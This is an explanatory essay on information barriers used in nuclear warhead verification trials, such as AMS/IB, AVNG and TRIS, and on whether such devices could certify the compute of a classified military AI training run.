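# Information barriers in warhead verification, and whether they could certify the size of a classified AI training run

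## Checking a secret without seeing it

If states agreed to limit the size of AI models, they would need a way to check that a rival's secret military training run stayed under the limit without learning anything else about it. A training run is the long computation that turns a large body of data into a working AI model, and a government that carries one out for its armed forces will want to hide almost everything about it. Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. Since the late 1980s, government laboratories, first in the United States and later in Russia, Britain, Norway and China, have worked on devices called information barriers, which examine a secret object and show an inspector only whether it passes a test.

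### Why a warhead is hard to inspect

For decades, arms inspectors did not need to examine warheads. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe how agreements between the United States and Russia counted warheads indirectly, by assigning an agreed number to each missile silo, submarine and bomber that carried them. This method would not work for a treaty that limited every warhead, including short-range weapons and those in storage. Inspectors would have to decide whether a container in a bunker, or one awaiting dismantlement, holds the warhead its owner declares. The owner could cheat by presenting a dummy with some nuclear material in it and keeping the real weapon.

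Radiation offers a way to tell the two apart. Every nuclear weapon contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both give off gamma rays and neutrons that a detector outside the container can often pick up. The detector counts how many gamma rays arrive at each energy. The resulting spectrum depends on which isotopes (variants of an element) are present, how much material there is and how it is arranged (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*).

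All nuclear weapon states treat the amount and configuration of the nuclear material in a given warhead as highly sensitive, and an inspector who took home a warhead's full radiation spectrum could use it to infer details of the design. If the inspector came from a state without nuclear weapons, the measurement would also spread weapons knowledge. Taking a less detailed measurement would help little, because it would be easier to build a dummy that produced the same reading.

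### One device and two suspicious owners

The laboratories chose to use an information barrier, a combination of hardware and procedures that lets a device process secret measurements without anyone seeing them and release only an agreed, minimal result, such as a pass or a fail. The host owns the secret object or facility, and the inspector wants assurance about it. (Computer scientists, in a parallel literature, call them the prover and the verifier.) In a typical inspection, the host would bring out a closed container, the device would measure it for some minutes or hours, and one of two lights would come on to show the result.

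The device can check an item in two ways before it turns on a light. It can test an attribute, which is a property with a public limit, such as "more than 500 grams of plutonium", to see whether the item meets that limit. Host and inspector have to agree on the properties and limits beforehand, and an item may have to pass several such tests. The device can also compare each item with a template, which is a stored measurement of a trusted reference item, such as a warhead that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. The template is itself secret, so someone has to guard it between inspections.

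Even a single pass/fail light reveals some information, and how much depends on the question. A limit of 500 grams is harmless for the United States because, as Yan and Glaser note, the government has already made public that every American plutonium pit (the core of a warhead) contains at least that much, so a pass reveals nothing new about the mass. But if the inspector could change the limit and ask again, each answer would halve the range of possible masses, and *n* questions would shrink a range of width *W* to *W*/2ⁿ. Ten questions would narrow a mass between zero and eight kilograms to within eight grams. A barrier therefore needs a fixed question and a fixed number of uses, however good its electronics are. The same arithmetic applies to any device that compares a secret number with a limit, including one that checks the size of a training run.

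The host and the inspector both have to trust the same device. In certification, the host satisfies itself that the device leaks nothing secret, whether on purpose, by accident or during a malfunction. In authentication, the inspector satisfies itself that the device measures accurately and has no hidden switch that would let the host force a pass.

Each process interferes with the other. If the inspector builds the device, the host cannot let it near a warhead unexamined, since it might contain a radio transmitter, or spare memory that keeps the full spectrum for later. It might also have a side channel, an unintended path by which a device gives away information, such as a light that takes slightly longer to come on when the core is heavier. So the host's experts take the device apart and study it. The inspector must then consider what they may have added. A small change would be enough,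 such as a routine that shows a pass whenever somebody places a weak extra radiation source beside the detector.

The difficulty remains if the host builds the device instead. The inspector will want to examine it, and before any secret measurement the host has little reason to object. After the measurement, traces of classified data may remain in the device's memory or in some component that nobody thought of as storage, and an inspector who examined it could extract them. The host will therefore want to keep the device or destroy it. But this is when the inspector has most reason to open it, because only an examination after the measurement could confirm that the device that showed the pass was the one both sides had agreed on, and that the host had not altered it.

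One partial remedy is to run the device on an unclassified source whose properties both parties know. This catches a faulty instrument, but a host with a hidden switch would leave it off during the test. Another is random selection. Suppose the host delivers twenty identical devices, and the inspector randomly picks one to use in the inspection and ten others to take home and dismantle. If the host had altered one device, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of the inspector using it. Altering more would not help the host, because the inspector would probably find one among the ten. This calculation holds only if the inspector can recognise an altered device when dismantling it, and if nobody can touch the chosen device between the draw and the measurement. The inspector still cannot open the device used in the inspection.

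Kütt and Glaser, physicists who have built information barriers themselves, attribute the dilemma to a lack of trust in the electronics. They consider a system viable if the host would not object to its use on classified items and the inspector would have high confidence in the result, which might require direct access to the equipment after the inspection. In 2019 they concluded that no system had ever met both conditions at once. No state has yet accepted an information barrier for use under a treaty.

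### What a training run would have to hide

A treaty on AI models would most likely limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers perform while training a model. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's billions or trillions of internal numbers, and each round takes a great many operations. A compute threshold is a limit on the total, for example 10²⁶ operations.

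Regulators already use such thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Regulators use compute partly because larger runs have generally produced more capable models, and partly because compute is easier to determine than capability. A developer can estimate a run's compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. A large run also requires a large facility. An accelerator, a specialised chip for training AI models, would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at a sustained 10¹⁵ per second. Ten thousand of them could do it in a little under four months, but they would need a building to house them and a great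 deal of electricity.

A threshold is still a crude tool, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations. A limit that looks strict when diplomats sign it may be loose a few years later. Existing law also helps little with military systems. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives nobody a right to ask about a classified run.

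If a rival state did have that right, the simplest way to satisfy it would be to give inspectors the complete records of the run and let them count the operations. This would be equivalent to handing over a warhead's full radiation spectrum. The records would expose the training data, which in a military run could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. They could also expose the finished model, a file that a rival could copy and use. Because training works the data into the model, a stolen copy might also reveal some of the intelligence in that data.

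A host could also reveal secrets about the run without anyone seeing its data. The records may reveal the run's purpose, since training on satellite images leaves different records from training on intercepted messages. A rival who saw the schedule would learn roughly when to expect a new capability, or that an earlier attempt had failed. Capacity, meaning how many accelerators the host has and how fast it can run them, may matter most to military planners, because it indicates what the host could train next and how quickly it could break out of the agreement. The exact number of operations is sensitive because it can reveal capacity. An inspector who learns that a run used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 50 days can calculate the facility's average speed, which isn't possible from knowing only that the run stayed below 10²⁶.

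### Classified training in the United States

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained on the data in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would get access only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intended to try the method first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

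The report described a plan and relied on a single unnamed defence official. There seems to have been no public confirmation since then that such training has begun. It would differ in kind from the US military's earlier use of models in classified settings, where they could read secret documents and answer questions about them but did not learn from them. A model trained on such documents would itself need protection.

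The department has confirmed the use of commercial models on its secret networks. The War Department's (formerly the Defense Department's) *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that agreed to deploy their systems there: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) dated the announcement to 1 May and explained that some press reports counted seven companies because Oracle joined the list later that day. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that Impact Level 6 handles information up to the secret level. The department's announcement concerns deployment for "lawful operational use" and does not mention training, so it does not confirm the March report.

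It does show that the companies and the secure networks are in place, and increasingly the hardware is too. An official notice of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy lists expanding computing infrastructure among its aims. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the two firms would run an AI cloud for US intelligence and defence inside data centres accredited for highly sensitive material. The department has also decided against depending on one supplier. It had left out Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after a dispute over limits on military use. By September, about 90 percent of the move to other vendors was complete, according to the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, quoted by Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. With several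 vendors, an inspector would probably have to consider several places where a classified run could happen.

OpenAI, one of these suppliers, explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of the safety software around them, and that OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government. It argued that this arrangement would let it verify for itself that nobody crossed its limits on use. A rival state could never get cleared staff in the building or its own software on the servers, so a sealed device that both sides trust would be worth having.

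The March plan also affects what such a device would need to count. The plan starts from a copy of an existing model, and further training usually takes far less compute than training a model from scratch. The classified training could therefore fall well below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still involve the most sensitive data. Most of the compute would have been used earlier, on a company's own premises and under ordinary commercial secrecy. If an agreement counted only the classified training, the total might never come near the limit. Counting both stages of training would require evidence from the company as well as the classified site.

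## The attribute system the United States showed to Russia

On 16 August 2000, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, American scientists measured the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon inside a sealed system while a delegation of Russian officials watched. They used the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier (AMS/IB), and the event was called the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration. *Confirmation of Nuclear Treaty Limited Items* (MacArthur, Hauck and Smith, 2013) describes AMS/IB as the only attribute system that had by then measured a classified weapon component in front of an audience without security clearances.

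### What each party wanted

The United States was helping Russia to build a store at Mayak, in the southern Urals, for up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium. Congress had asked for assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons (Avens, Doyle and Mullen, 2001, *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*). Russia treated the mass and isotopic composition of its plutonium as classified, so an inspector could not simply record its radiation. The American laboratories hoped to persuade Russia that an information barrier would protect such secrets, so they demonstrated one at Los Alamos using a secret of their own. The United States acted as host and Russia as inspector, the reverse of their planned roles at Mayak.

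The demonstration also had to convince the visitors that an inspector could authenticate the system. *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999), which sets out the system's requirements, describes the two goals as "generally competing and mutually exclusive".

Much of the groundwork came from the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1996. The IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, was to inspect plutonium released from the US and Russian weapons programmes. *Attribute measurement systems prototypes and equipment in the United States* traces the three parties' technical talks to an equipment demonstration at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California in December 1997.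 Los Alamos showed the first full prototype in June 1999.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a problem particular to the IAEA. Its inspectors like to test an instrument on reference samples from the inventory they are about to check. They could not verify a sample of classified plutonium without learning classified information, so they would have to test the instrument on unclassified material that might be quite different. The AMS/IB was formally separate from the Initiative, but many of the same American and Russian experts worked on both, and they followed the Initiative's draft specifications for the AMS/IB where they could.

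### Six tests for plutonium

The system tested six attributes, each against a limit that both sides knew.

| Attribute | What an item needed for a pass |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Several characteristic gamma-ray peaks, at the five-sigma level |
| Isotopic ratio | Less than 0.1 plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams of plutonium |
| Age | Last purification before 1 January 1997 |
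| Absence of oxide | No more than one of two signs of oxide |
| Symmetry | No detector bank more than 15 percent from the average of all eight |

The presence test would catch a container that held some other radioactive material. Random variation in the background would produce a five-sigma peak about once in 3.5 million tries. The isotopic ratio separates weapon-grade plutonium from most of the plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel. Plutonium-240 builds up as fuel stays in a reactor, and weapon designers want little of it.

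The age test relies on plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purification removes the americium, so the amount in an item indicates how long ago its plutonium was last purified. A host that tried to pass off newly produced plutonium as old weapon material would fail the test.

Weapon cores are usually metal, while plutonium from civil reprocessing is usually an oxide powder. The system looked for two signs of oxide. The first was a high value of a quantity called alpha, the ratio of neutrons emitted when the plutonium's alpha particles strike oxygen to neutrons from spontaneous fission. The second was a gamma-ray peak at an energy of 871 kiloelectronvolts (keV), which can accompany oxygen. The system reported oxide only if alpha exceeded 0.5 and the peak was present at the three-sigma level, so an oxide item that showed only one sign would pass.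 The symmetry test compared neutron counts on different sides of the item. A core in the middle of its container should give similar counts on all sides, but a loose pile of scrap probably would not.

Mass took the most work because no single detector could measure it. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons almost at once. A neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. From these rates, its software calculates the mass of plutonium-240, alpha, and how far the neutrons multiply by causing further fissions. The gamma-ray detector supplies the ratio *r* of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. An item with *m* grams of plutonium-240 then holds about *m* + *m*/*r* grams of plutonium, ignoring small amounts of other isotopes. Sixty grams of plutonium-240 at a ratio of 0.06 would mean a little over a kilogram in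 total. For a weapon component, both inputs are secret, so the calculation had to take place behind the barrier.

The limits could not be secret, since both sides had to negotiate them and the inspector had to know what a green light meant. MacArthur, Hauck and Smith add that the reason for choosing an attribute must be harmless too. A limit of 3.2 kilograms, for example, would make people ask why the host had agreed to that figure. The 500-gram figure and the ratio of 0.1 were both already public. The plutonium disposal agreement that the United States and Russia concluded in 2000, quoted in a later National Academies report, sets 0.10 as the upper bound on that ratio for weapon-grade material.

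### From the detectors to the lights

*Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier for the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration* (MacArthur, 1999) describes three detectors around a single measuring position. A medium-sized germanium crystal recorded gamma rays around 300 keV, to find americium, and around 600 keV, to detect plutonium and measure its isotopic ratio. A larger crystal looked for signs of oxygen around 900 keV. Thirty-six helium-3 tubes, in eight groups within the polyethylene walls of a rectangular well, counted neutrons.

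Cables carried the signals to a shielded cabinet containing five small computers. Four analysed the detector signals, and the fifth, the computational block, combined their results and compared them with limits held in read-only memory. The four analysing computers were connected only through the fifth, so experts could test each one alone. All five were simple commercial boards running DOS on a 386 or 486 processor, according to Kütt and Glaser. The team disabled unneeded functions but left them on the boards, where an inspector would still have had to account for them.

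The results left the cabinet through a data barrier, hardware that the software could not reprogram. It sent light along optical fibres in one direction, to the display. Each test result first passed through a flip-flop, a circuit that holds a single bit, which could change only once per measurement. A hidden program therefore could not reveal the mass by blinking a result light. MacArthur wanted hardware outside the computers' control to trigger the flip-flops, but in the demonstration system the fifth computer did it. The signals for "measurement complete" and "error" went through filters that blocked rapid changes.

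Sixteen lights stood outside, including a red and a green one for each of the six attributes. Six results make 64 possible patterns, so one measurement could disclose at most six bits through the attribute lights. If every genuine component gets six green lights, the inspector learns only that the item met the published limits.

The cabinet weakened radio emissions at one gigahertz by a factor of about a thousand, and a filter on the mains supply kept signals from escaping along the power line. The detectors and their cables sat outside the cabinet in their own shielding. A switch would cut the power if an intruder opened a germanium detector's housing, but the team could not fit one to the neutron counter and relied on rules about who could go near it.

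A device called the security watchdog, built from relays with no software, protected against intrusion and controlled the power to everything else. *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 2000) describes how it kept two operating modes separate. In open mode, inspectors could look at the full data with the cabinet doors open, but only with an unclassified source in the well. In secure mode, the doors were shut and the lights were the only output.

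The container determined which mode was possible by pressing push-buttons in the detector well. An ordinary container pressed both buttons, a specially modified container for unclassified sources pressed one, and an empty well left both unpressed. Opening a cabinet door cut the power at once. About twenty seconds later the watchdog restored it, but only if the modified container was in place. The computers kept measurements in memory that loses its contents without power, and operators could also restart the computers to overwrite that memory before anyone opened the doors. A broken wire would generally leave the system off.

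These switches were connected to the computers only through the power supply, so the software received no signal about whether the item was classified. That removed the simplest way to build a device that gives correct results during tests and false ones during inspections. But the software still received the radiation data, and a hidden routine could have recognised the reference sources by their spectra and treated everything else differently. Only a close examination of the programs could rule that out.

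### The demonstration in order

After the first visitors arrived, the Americans started the system, measured the background radiation and calibrated the detectors. They then measured two unclassified sources in open mode. One was an asymmetric array of fuel-grade plutonium metal plates with a high share of plutonium-240. The other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide.

The plates should have failed the tests for isotopic ratio and symmetry, and passed the test for absence of oxide. The powder should have failed the oxide test but passed the mass test, since 1.5 kilograms of the oxide contains about 1.3 kilograms of plutonium. Neither source was an obvious failure on the other three tests, for presence, mass and age, so the visitors might not have noticed a mass light that was stuck on green. Their best protection against this was the open-mode data, which they could compare with the lights.

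Next the team put the system into secure mode and measured the weapon component. Avens, Doyle and Mullen report that the demonstration showed, without releasing classified information, that the component had the weapon-grade characteristics the Americans had declared. The Russians then chose one of the two earlier sources, the oxide, to be measured again in secure mode. They had already seen its full data, so if the lights matched, that would suggest that the system behaved the same way with its doors shut.

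Finally, the Americans showed that the watchdog shut the system down when someone tried to breach the barrier. They then switched everything off and invited the visitors to examine the equipment and question the experts.

The demonstration did more for certification than for authentication. The United States had been willing to measure one of its own weapon components in front of Russian officials, which is good evidence that its security staff trusted the barrier. The Russians had less reason to trust it, because the Americans had built the system and supplied every source. Whiteson and MacArthur had anticipated this problem. In a truly blind test, the inspector would bring an object whose contents the host did not know, but they doubted that this would be possible because a state has to track all its plutonium. They suggested letting inspectors use their own instruments to check the host's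 reference sources. Even with such checks, governments would still have needed components they could trust, and *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System* describes the barrier as "a prototype meant only for demonstration purposes".

The barrier also made faults harder for its own builders to diagnose. Langner and colleagues recall that both early prototypes, the 1999 one and the AMS/IB, developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. The engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode hid the diagnostic information from them too. The paper proposes showing the host error codes on a private display, behind a one-way data barrier so that the inspector could be sure the host was not interfering.

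### Later systems and the Russian-built AVNG

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (June 2001) specified a reduced version for the Russian store. American laboratories later built the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System, which *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* dates to 2005–2008. It used as many off-the-shelf parts as possible, and a single computer running Windows XP Embedded replaced the separate DOS machines. The barrier was a simple 8-bit chip with custom software. The *Review* concluded that commercial parts made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, unsurprisingly, since an inspector has to trust an entire commercial operating system. Kütt and Glaser report that nobody built a prototype of the proposed third generation.

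Russia built the other main descendant, the AVNG (Attribute Verification System with Neutrons and Gammas), to the Trilateral Initiative's specifications. VNIIEF, the nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, developed it. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, dates the contract to November 2001. The system tested for the presence of plutonium, an isotopic ratio below 0.1, and a mass above two kilograms. Like the AMS/IB, it had an open and a secure mode, and grooves in the sides of a container marked its contents as unclassified. In 2005, *Progress of the AVNG System*, by Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, described construction as nearly complete, but the laboratory did not assemble the whole system until 2009.

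VNIIEF demonstrated the system to American observers over three days that June. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues explain in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the observers sat in a conference room in an open part of the site while the measurements took place in a secure area. They followed the work by telephone and each afternoon watched videos of that morning's work. To check that the videos were genuine, the Americans gave the Russians objects nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, which then appeared in that day's video. They also asked the operators by telephone to wave at the camera, and once chose which plutonium source would be measured next.

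Laboratories in Russia had made four plutonium sources with certified contents. The expected results follow from the limits.

| Source | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Plutonium | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 1 kg | Pass | Fail |
| B | 0.07 | 3.5 kg | Pass | Pass |
| C | 0.25 | 1 kg | Fail | Fail |
| D | 0.10 | 2 kg | On the limit | On the limit |

The operators measured A, B and C in open mode, along with an "imitator" that gave off neutrons from californium and gamma rays from europium but held no plutonium. Kondratov and colleagues report that the lights were correct every time, and source B turned all three green. Source D does not appear in their sequence of measurements. It would have been a useful test, since small measurement errors could change its lights from one run to the next. Those changes would also leak information, because over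 many runs the share of green lights would indicate how close an item was to the limit.

The operators measured plutonium in secure mode only once, using source C, and filled in the grooves on its container so that the system would treat it as classified. The demonstration therefore involved no classified item, and source C should fail two of the three tests. The Russians also opened a door during secure operation, cut the power and pressed the emergency stop, and the system shut down as designed.

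The demonstration fulfilled the contract, but there was no inspection regime in which to use the AVNG. Writing from Livermore, Luke (2010) concluded in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that the project had proved adversaries could design a measuring system together, helped by monthly calls and, early on, two meetings a year. He also thought it had taken much too long, with staff turnover, budgets and policymakers all causing delays. The two countries' barriers had turned out alike, which he attributed mostly to both sides hiding the same kinds of information. He could not say whether new joint designs would come soon. In 2013, MacArthur, Hauck and Smith still described warhead measurements as something for future treaties.

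### Passing without being a warhead

Source B, the only item that turned every light green at Sarov, was a canister of plutonium oxide powder. Razinkov and colleagues state that VNIIEF made the sources from mixtures of plutonium from two types of reactor, so the powder had never been a weapon core. The AVNG was working correctly, since the powder met all three limits.

The AMS/IB would have caught the powder if both signs of oxide appeared, but a host could still pass its six tests while keeping back plutonium. A 600-gram ball of old weapon-grade plutonium metal, about four centimetres across, should pass all six if placed in the middle of a container. The symmetry test would be little help, because a small lump at the centre sends neutrons evenly in every direction. If the genuine core contained four kilograms, the host could show the inspector the ball and keep 3.4 kilograms. If ten thousand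 containers each passed a 500-gram minimum, the inspector could be sure of only five tonnes of plutonium in total, compared with twenty tonnes for a two-kilogram minimum.

Kane, Lemley and colleagues made this objection in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (2000), a month before the Los Alamos demonstration. They wrote that the attribute approach had begun with a "naive hope" that a few unclassified properties would distinguish weapons from everything else, including deliberate fakes. But weapon designs vary so much that limits wide enough to admit all of them also admit objects that are not weapons. They also warned that californium could imitate a weapon's neutrons. The imitator at Sarov failed because it contained no plutonium, but a thin layer of weapon-grade plutonium around a californium source might supply both the right gamma rays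 and enough neutrons, a combination the Sarov demonstration did not try.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the inspections. MacArthur, Hauck and Smith argue that attribute systems have advantages because each measurement stands alone, one device can check several types of warhead, and nobody has to guard classified data between inspections. Luke considered the approach "relatively adequate" for a regime meant to build confidence. It is much weaker for a treaty that gives a state credit for each warhead it dismantles, because the state then gains by presenting a fake.

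Negotiators cannot easily fix this by tightening the limits. Kane and colleagues point out that the size of a weapon's components would help tell a real core from a substitute, but a limit narrow enough to be useful would disclose the design. They proposed comparing such features with a stored template instead, so nobody would have to state the numbers.

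## Template matching, from Sandia's TRIS to an Apple IIe

With a template, the host and the inspector do not have to agree on how heavy or large a warhead's core should be, but they still need one warhead that both accept as genuine and an agreed rule for comparing other items with it. Russian specialists call a template a "passport", according to *Technology R&D for Arms Control* (2001), a survey by the US Energy Department's Office of Nonproliferation Research and Engineering.

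### Making and using a template

The reference item, which Yan and Glaser also call the "golden warhead", would usually come from a missile the inspector picks at random. This assumes that a state keeps working weapons on its missiles, because dummies would be useless in a war.

The host then puts the warhead in the kind of container that later items will come in, at a fixed distance from the detector. Both affect the measurement, and a different container would change the spectrum by absorbing and scattering the gamma rays differently. The device measures for a few minutes, counts the gamma rays in each of a small number of broad energy ranges, called bins, and stores the totals as the template.

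The inspector cannot take the template home, but a host with sole custody could replace it with a record of a dummy. Kane and colleagues suggested "dual key" storage, which neither side could open without the other. At a later inspection, the host presents an item and declares its type. The device measures the item under the same conditions, loads the template for that type and compares it with the new measurement.

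Inspectors had already made a simpler comparison under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union planned to station permitted SS-25 missiles at former bases of the banned SS-20, and the SS-25's launch canister was large enough to hide an SS-20. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both missiles and found significant differences between their warheads. Inspectors could then compare a closed canister with these measurements. They brought their own equipment and needed no information barrier, because they measured only the pattern of neutrons around the warhead.

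### The trials at Pantex

The United States also used templates on its own weapons. From 1994, staff at the Pantex plant in Texas, where the country assembles and dismantles its warheads, used a portable instrument from Sandia National Laboratories to confirm which type of pit a closed container held (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001, *Trusted Radiation Identification System*). Trusted employees recorded these templates and could check from the spectra that they came from real pits, but foreign inspectors would not be allowed to see the spectra.

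In 1997 Sandia demonstrated a version for arms control, the Radiation Inspection System (RIS), at Los Alamos and Pantex. At Pantex it identified an item in 30 seconds. But its only protection for secrets was an unclassified display, and it ran on a laptop, which an inspector could not easily examine.

*Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014), written by a Sandia specialist for a US–China workshop, summarises a trial of three template techniques at Pantex. RIS used a sodium iodide detector, which blurs neighbouring gamma-ray energies together. Brookhaven National Laboratory's Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET) used a germanium detector, which separates them much better. The Nuclear Weapons Identification System measured correlations between neutrons and gamma rays. In the trial, different types of weapon and component were clearly distinguishable, but individual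 items of the same type were very difficult to tell apart.

This would be good enough for a treaty that counts warheads by type, but it means that a template cannot show that a warhead entering a dismantlement plant is the same one that left a missile base a month earlier. Inspectors would still need seals and tags to follow it. Tewell adds that somebody would have to measure many like and unlike items to find out how close a match inspectors could demand.

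Published accounts classify CIVET differently. Kütt and Glaser describe it as an attribute system, but Yan and Glaser list it among the template systems. In the original proposal, *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (1988), Sastre doesn't commit to either method. He imagined an impartial inspector who examines everything, reports a single bit, and then has his memory erased. He proposed a computer to do the same job.

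CIVET, which Brookhaven built in the early 1990s, could either match templates or test attributes. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a circuit board with four removable memory cards, one of which held templates under the host's control. The operator's menu included a comparison of templates. The paper's Russian contributors, who were evaluating CIVET for possible use in Russia, analysed how such a system would test two attributes, the presence and the grade of plutonium. At Pantex its users set it up to match templates, and *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that it checked warheads and components in several other American exercises.

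Sastre also proposed that the host control the device before the measurement and check it for hidden transmitters. Afterwards the inspector would take it home under both sides' seals and dismantle it to look for tampering. He reasoned that the harm from leaking a weapon design is immediate and permanent, while a miscount discovered a few days later does limited harm. This arrangement would resolve the conflict between certification and authentication, but only if the host believed that nothing in the device could retain data without power. Sastre therefore wanted a computer with no hard disk and perhaps not even a clock battery. Sandia's designers later started from the view that protecting classified information came first, so the host had to supply the equipment.

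### Two computers in a welded case

Sandia developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) in 2000 and 2001 to give the RIS method a proper information barrier. Its detector is a sodium iodide crystal two inches across and two inches long. Unlike the germanium crystals in AMS/IB, it doesn't need cooling.

The electronics sit in a welded stainless steel case with a steel plate across the middle. On the "red" side, a computer processes the classified spectrum. On the "black" side, an identical computer runs a keypad and a small screen. The two exchange signals as light through pinholes in the plate. While the red computer holds classified data, it can send only whole-number codes, and the black computer displays the message assigned to each code in a fixed list. A hidden program might still leak data through the choice or timing of the codes, so the host would have to check the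 software as well as the wiring.

The case also protects the inspector. As a weld cools, its metal crystallises in a random pattern, which a scanner can record by inducing small electric (eddy) currents in the steel. A ten-minute scan identifies the case and can reveal holes that the eye would miss. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) presents scans of a test canister before and after pairs of holes, the smallest a sixteenth of an inch wide, were drilled and then plugged or welded. By then, Sandia was also studying why repeated scans of the same case varied.

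To check the software, the inspector types in a number, and the device calculates a hash of that number and its stored programs. A hash is a short value that changes if anyone alters the data. A second processor that the inspector already trusts should produce the same hash from the same number. The check did not cover data on one programmable chip in the original case, a gap Sandia closed in the next version.

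A digital signature protects the template. The host and the inspector each supply a random number, and the red computer uses both to make a private key, signs the template with it, and loses the key when the power goes off. Both parties can keep the matching public key, which verifies the signature. Neither can work out the private key alone, so a host that stored the template could not substitute another without the device detecting it. The signature proves that the template has not changed, but not that it came from a real warhead.

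TRIS reduces each spectrum to fewer than twenty numbers. Seager and colleagues describe 17 energy ranges, while Seager's later table lists 16 groups. These are probably the same scheme, because one of the 16 groups joins two separate ranges. TRIS leaves two groups out of the template comparison, one because small calibration errors would distort it and the other because it varies too much between plutonium samples.

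Each remaining group has its own tolerance, which for several is one percent. The tolerance is 20 percent around the main americium line, which depends on the plutonium's age, and 30 percent around a uranium-232 line, which varies between batches of highly enriched uranium. The wider tolerances keep the device from rejecting genuine warheads, but they would also give someone building a dummy the most freedom.

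Yan and Glaser report that TRIS reliably identified various types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex. The tests and the weapons were both American, so the tests could not show whether a foreign inspector would trust the result.

### Putting a number on a match

TRIS and the later Princeton devices use a standard statistic called chi-squared to decide whether an item matches. In the simple version that Kütt and Glaser use, *M* is the number of gamma rays that the device counts in a bin, *T* is the number in the template, and the device adds up the results for all bins:

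χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

Radioactive decay is random, so even a perfect match will not give exactly the same counts. A bin that should receive *T* counts will typically be off by about the square root of *T*. After the squared difference is divided by *T*, each bin of a matching item therefore contributes about 1, however many counts it holds. Here is an invented example with four bins and 10,000 counts.

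| Bin | Template | Matching item | Adds to χ² | Altered item | Adds to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,040 | 0.40 | 3,800 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 2,955 | 0.68 | 3,000 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,015 | 0.11 | 2,300 | 45.00 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 990 | 0.10 | 900 | 10.00 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 10,000 | 65.00 |

With four bins and a fixed total, a matching item would score above 16 by chance only about once in a thousand measurements. If the parties set the limit there, the first item passes easily and the second fails. Most of the difference comes from the third bin, where the altered item has 15 percent too many counts.

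A longer measurement lets the device catch smaller differences. If it had stopped at 1,000 counts, with the same proportion of counts in each bin, the altered item would have scored 6.5 and passed. But more counts also increase the effect of harmless differences between genuine warheads on the score. Suppose a genuine warhead differs from the template by one percent in every bin, up in some and down in others. With 262,144 counts, this adds about 26 to chi-squared, on top of the 11 or so that chance contributes when there are 12 bins. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) uses a notional limit of 30 for such a device, so this warhead would fail more often than not.

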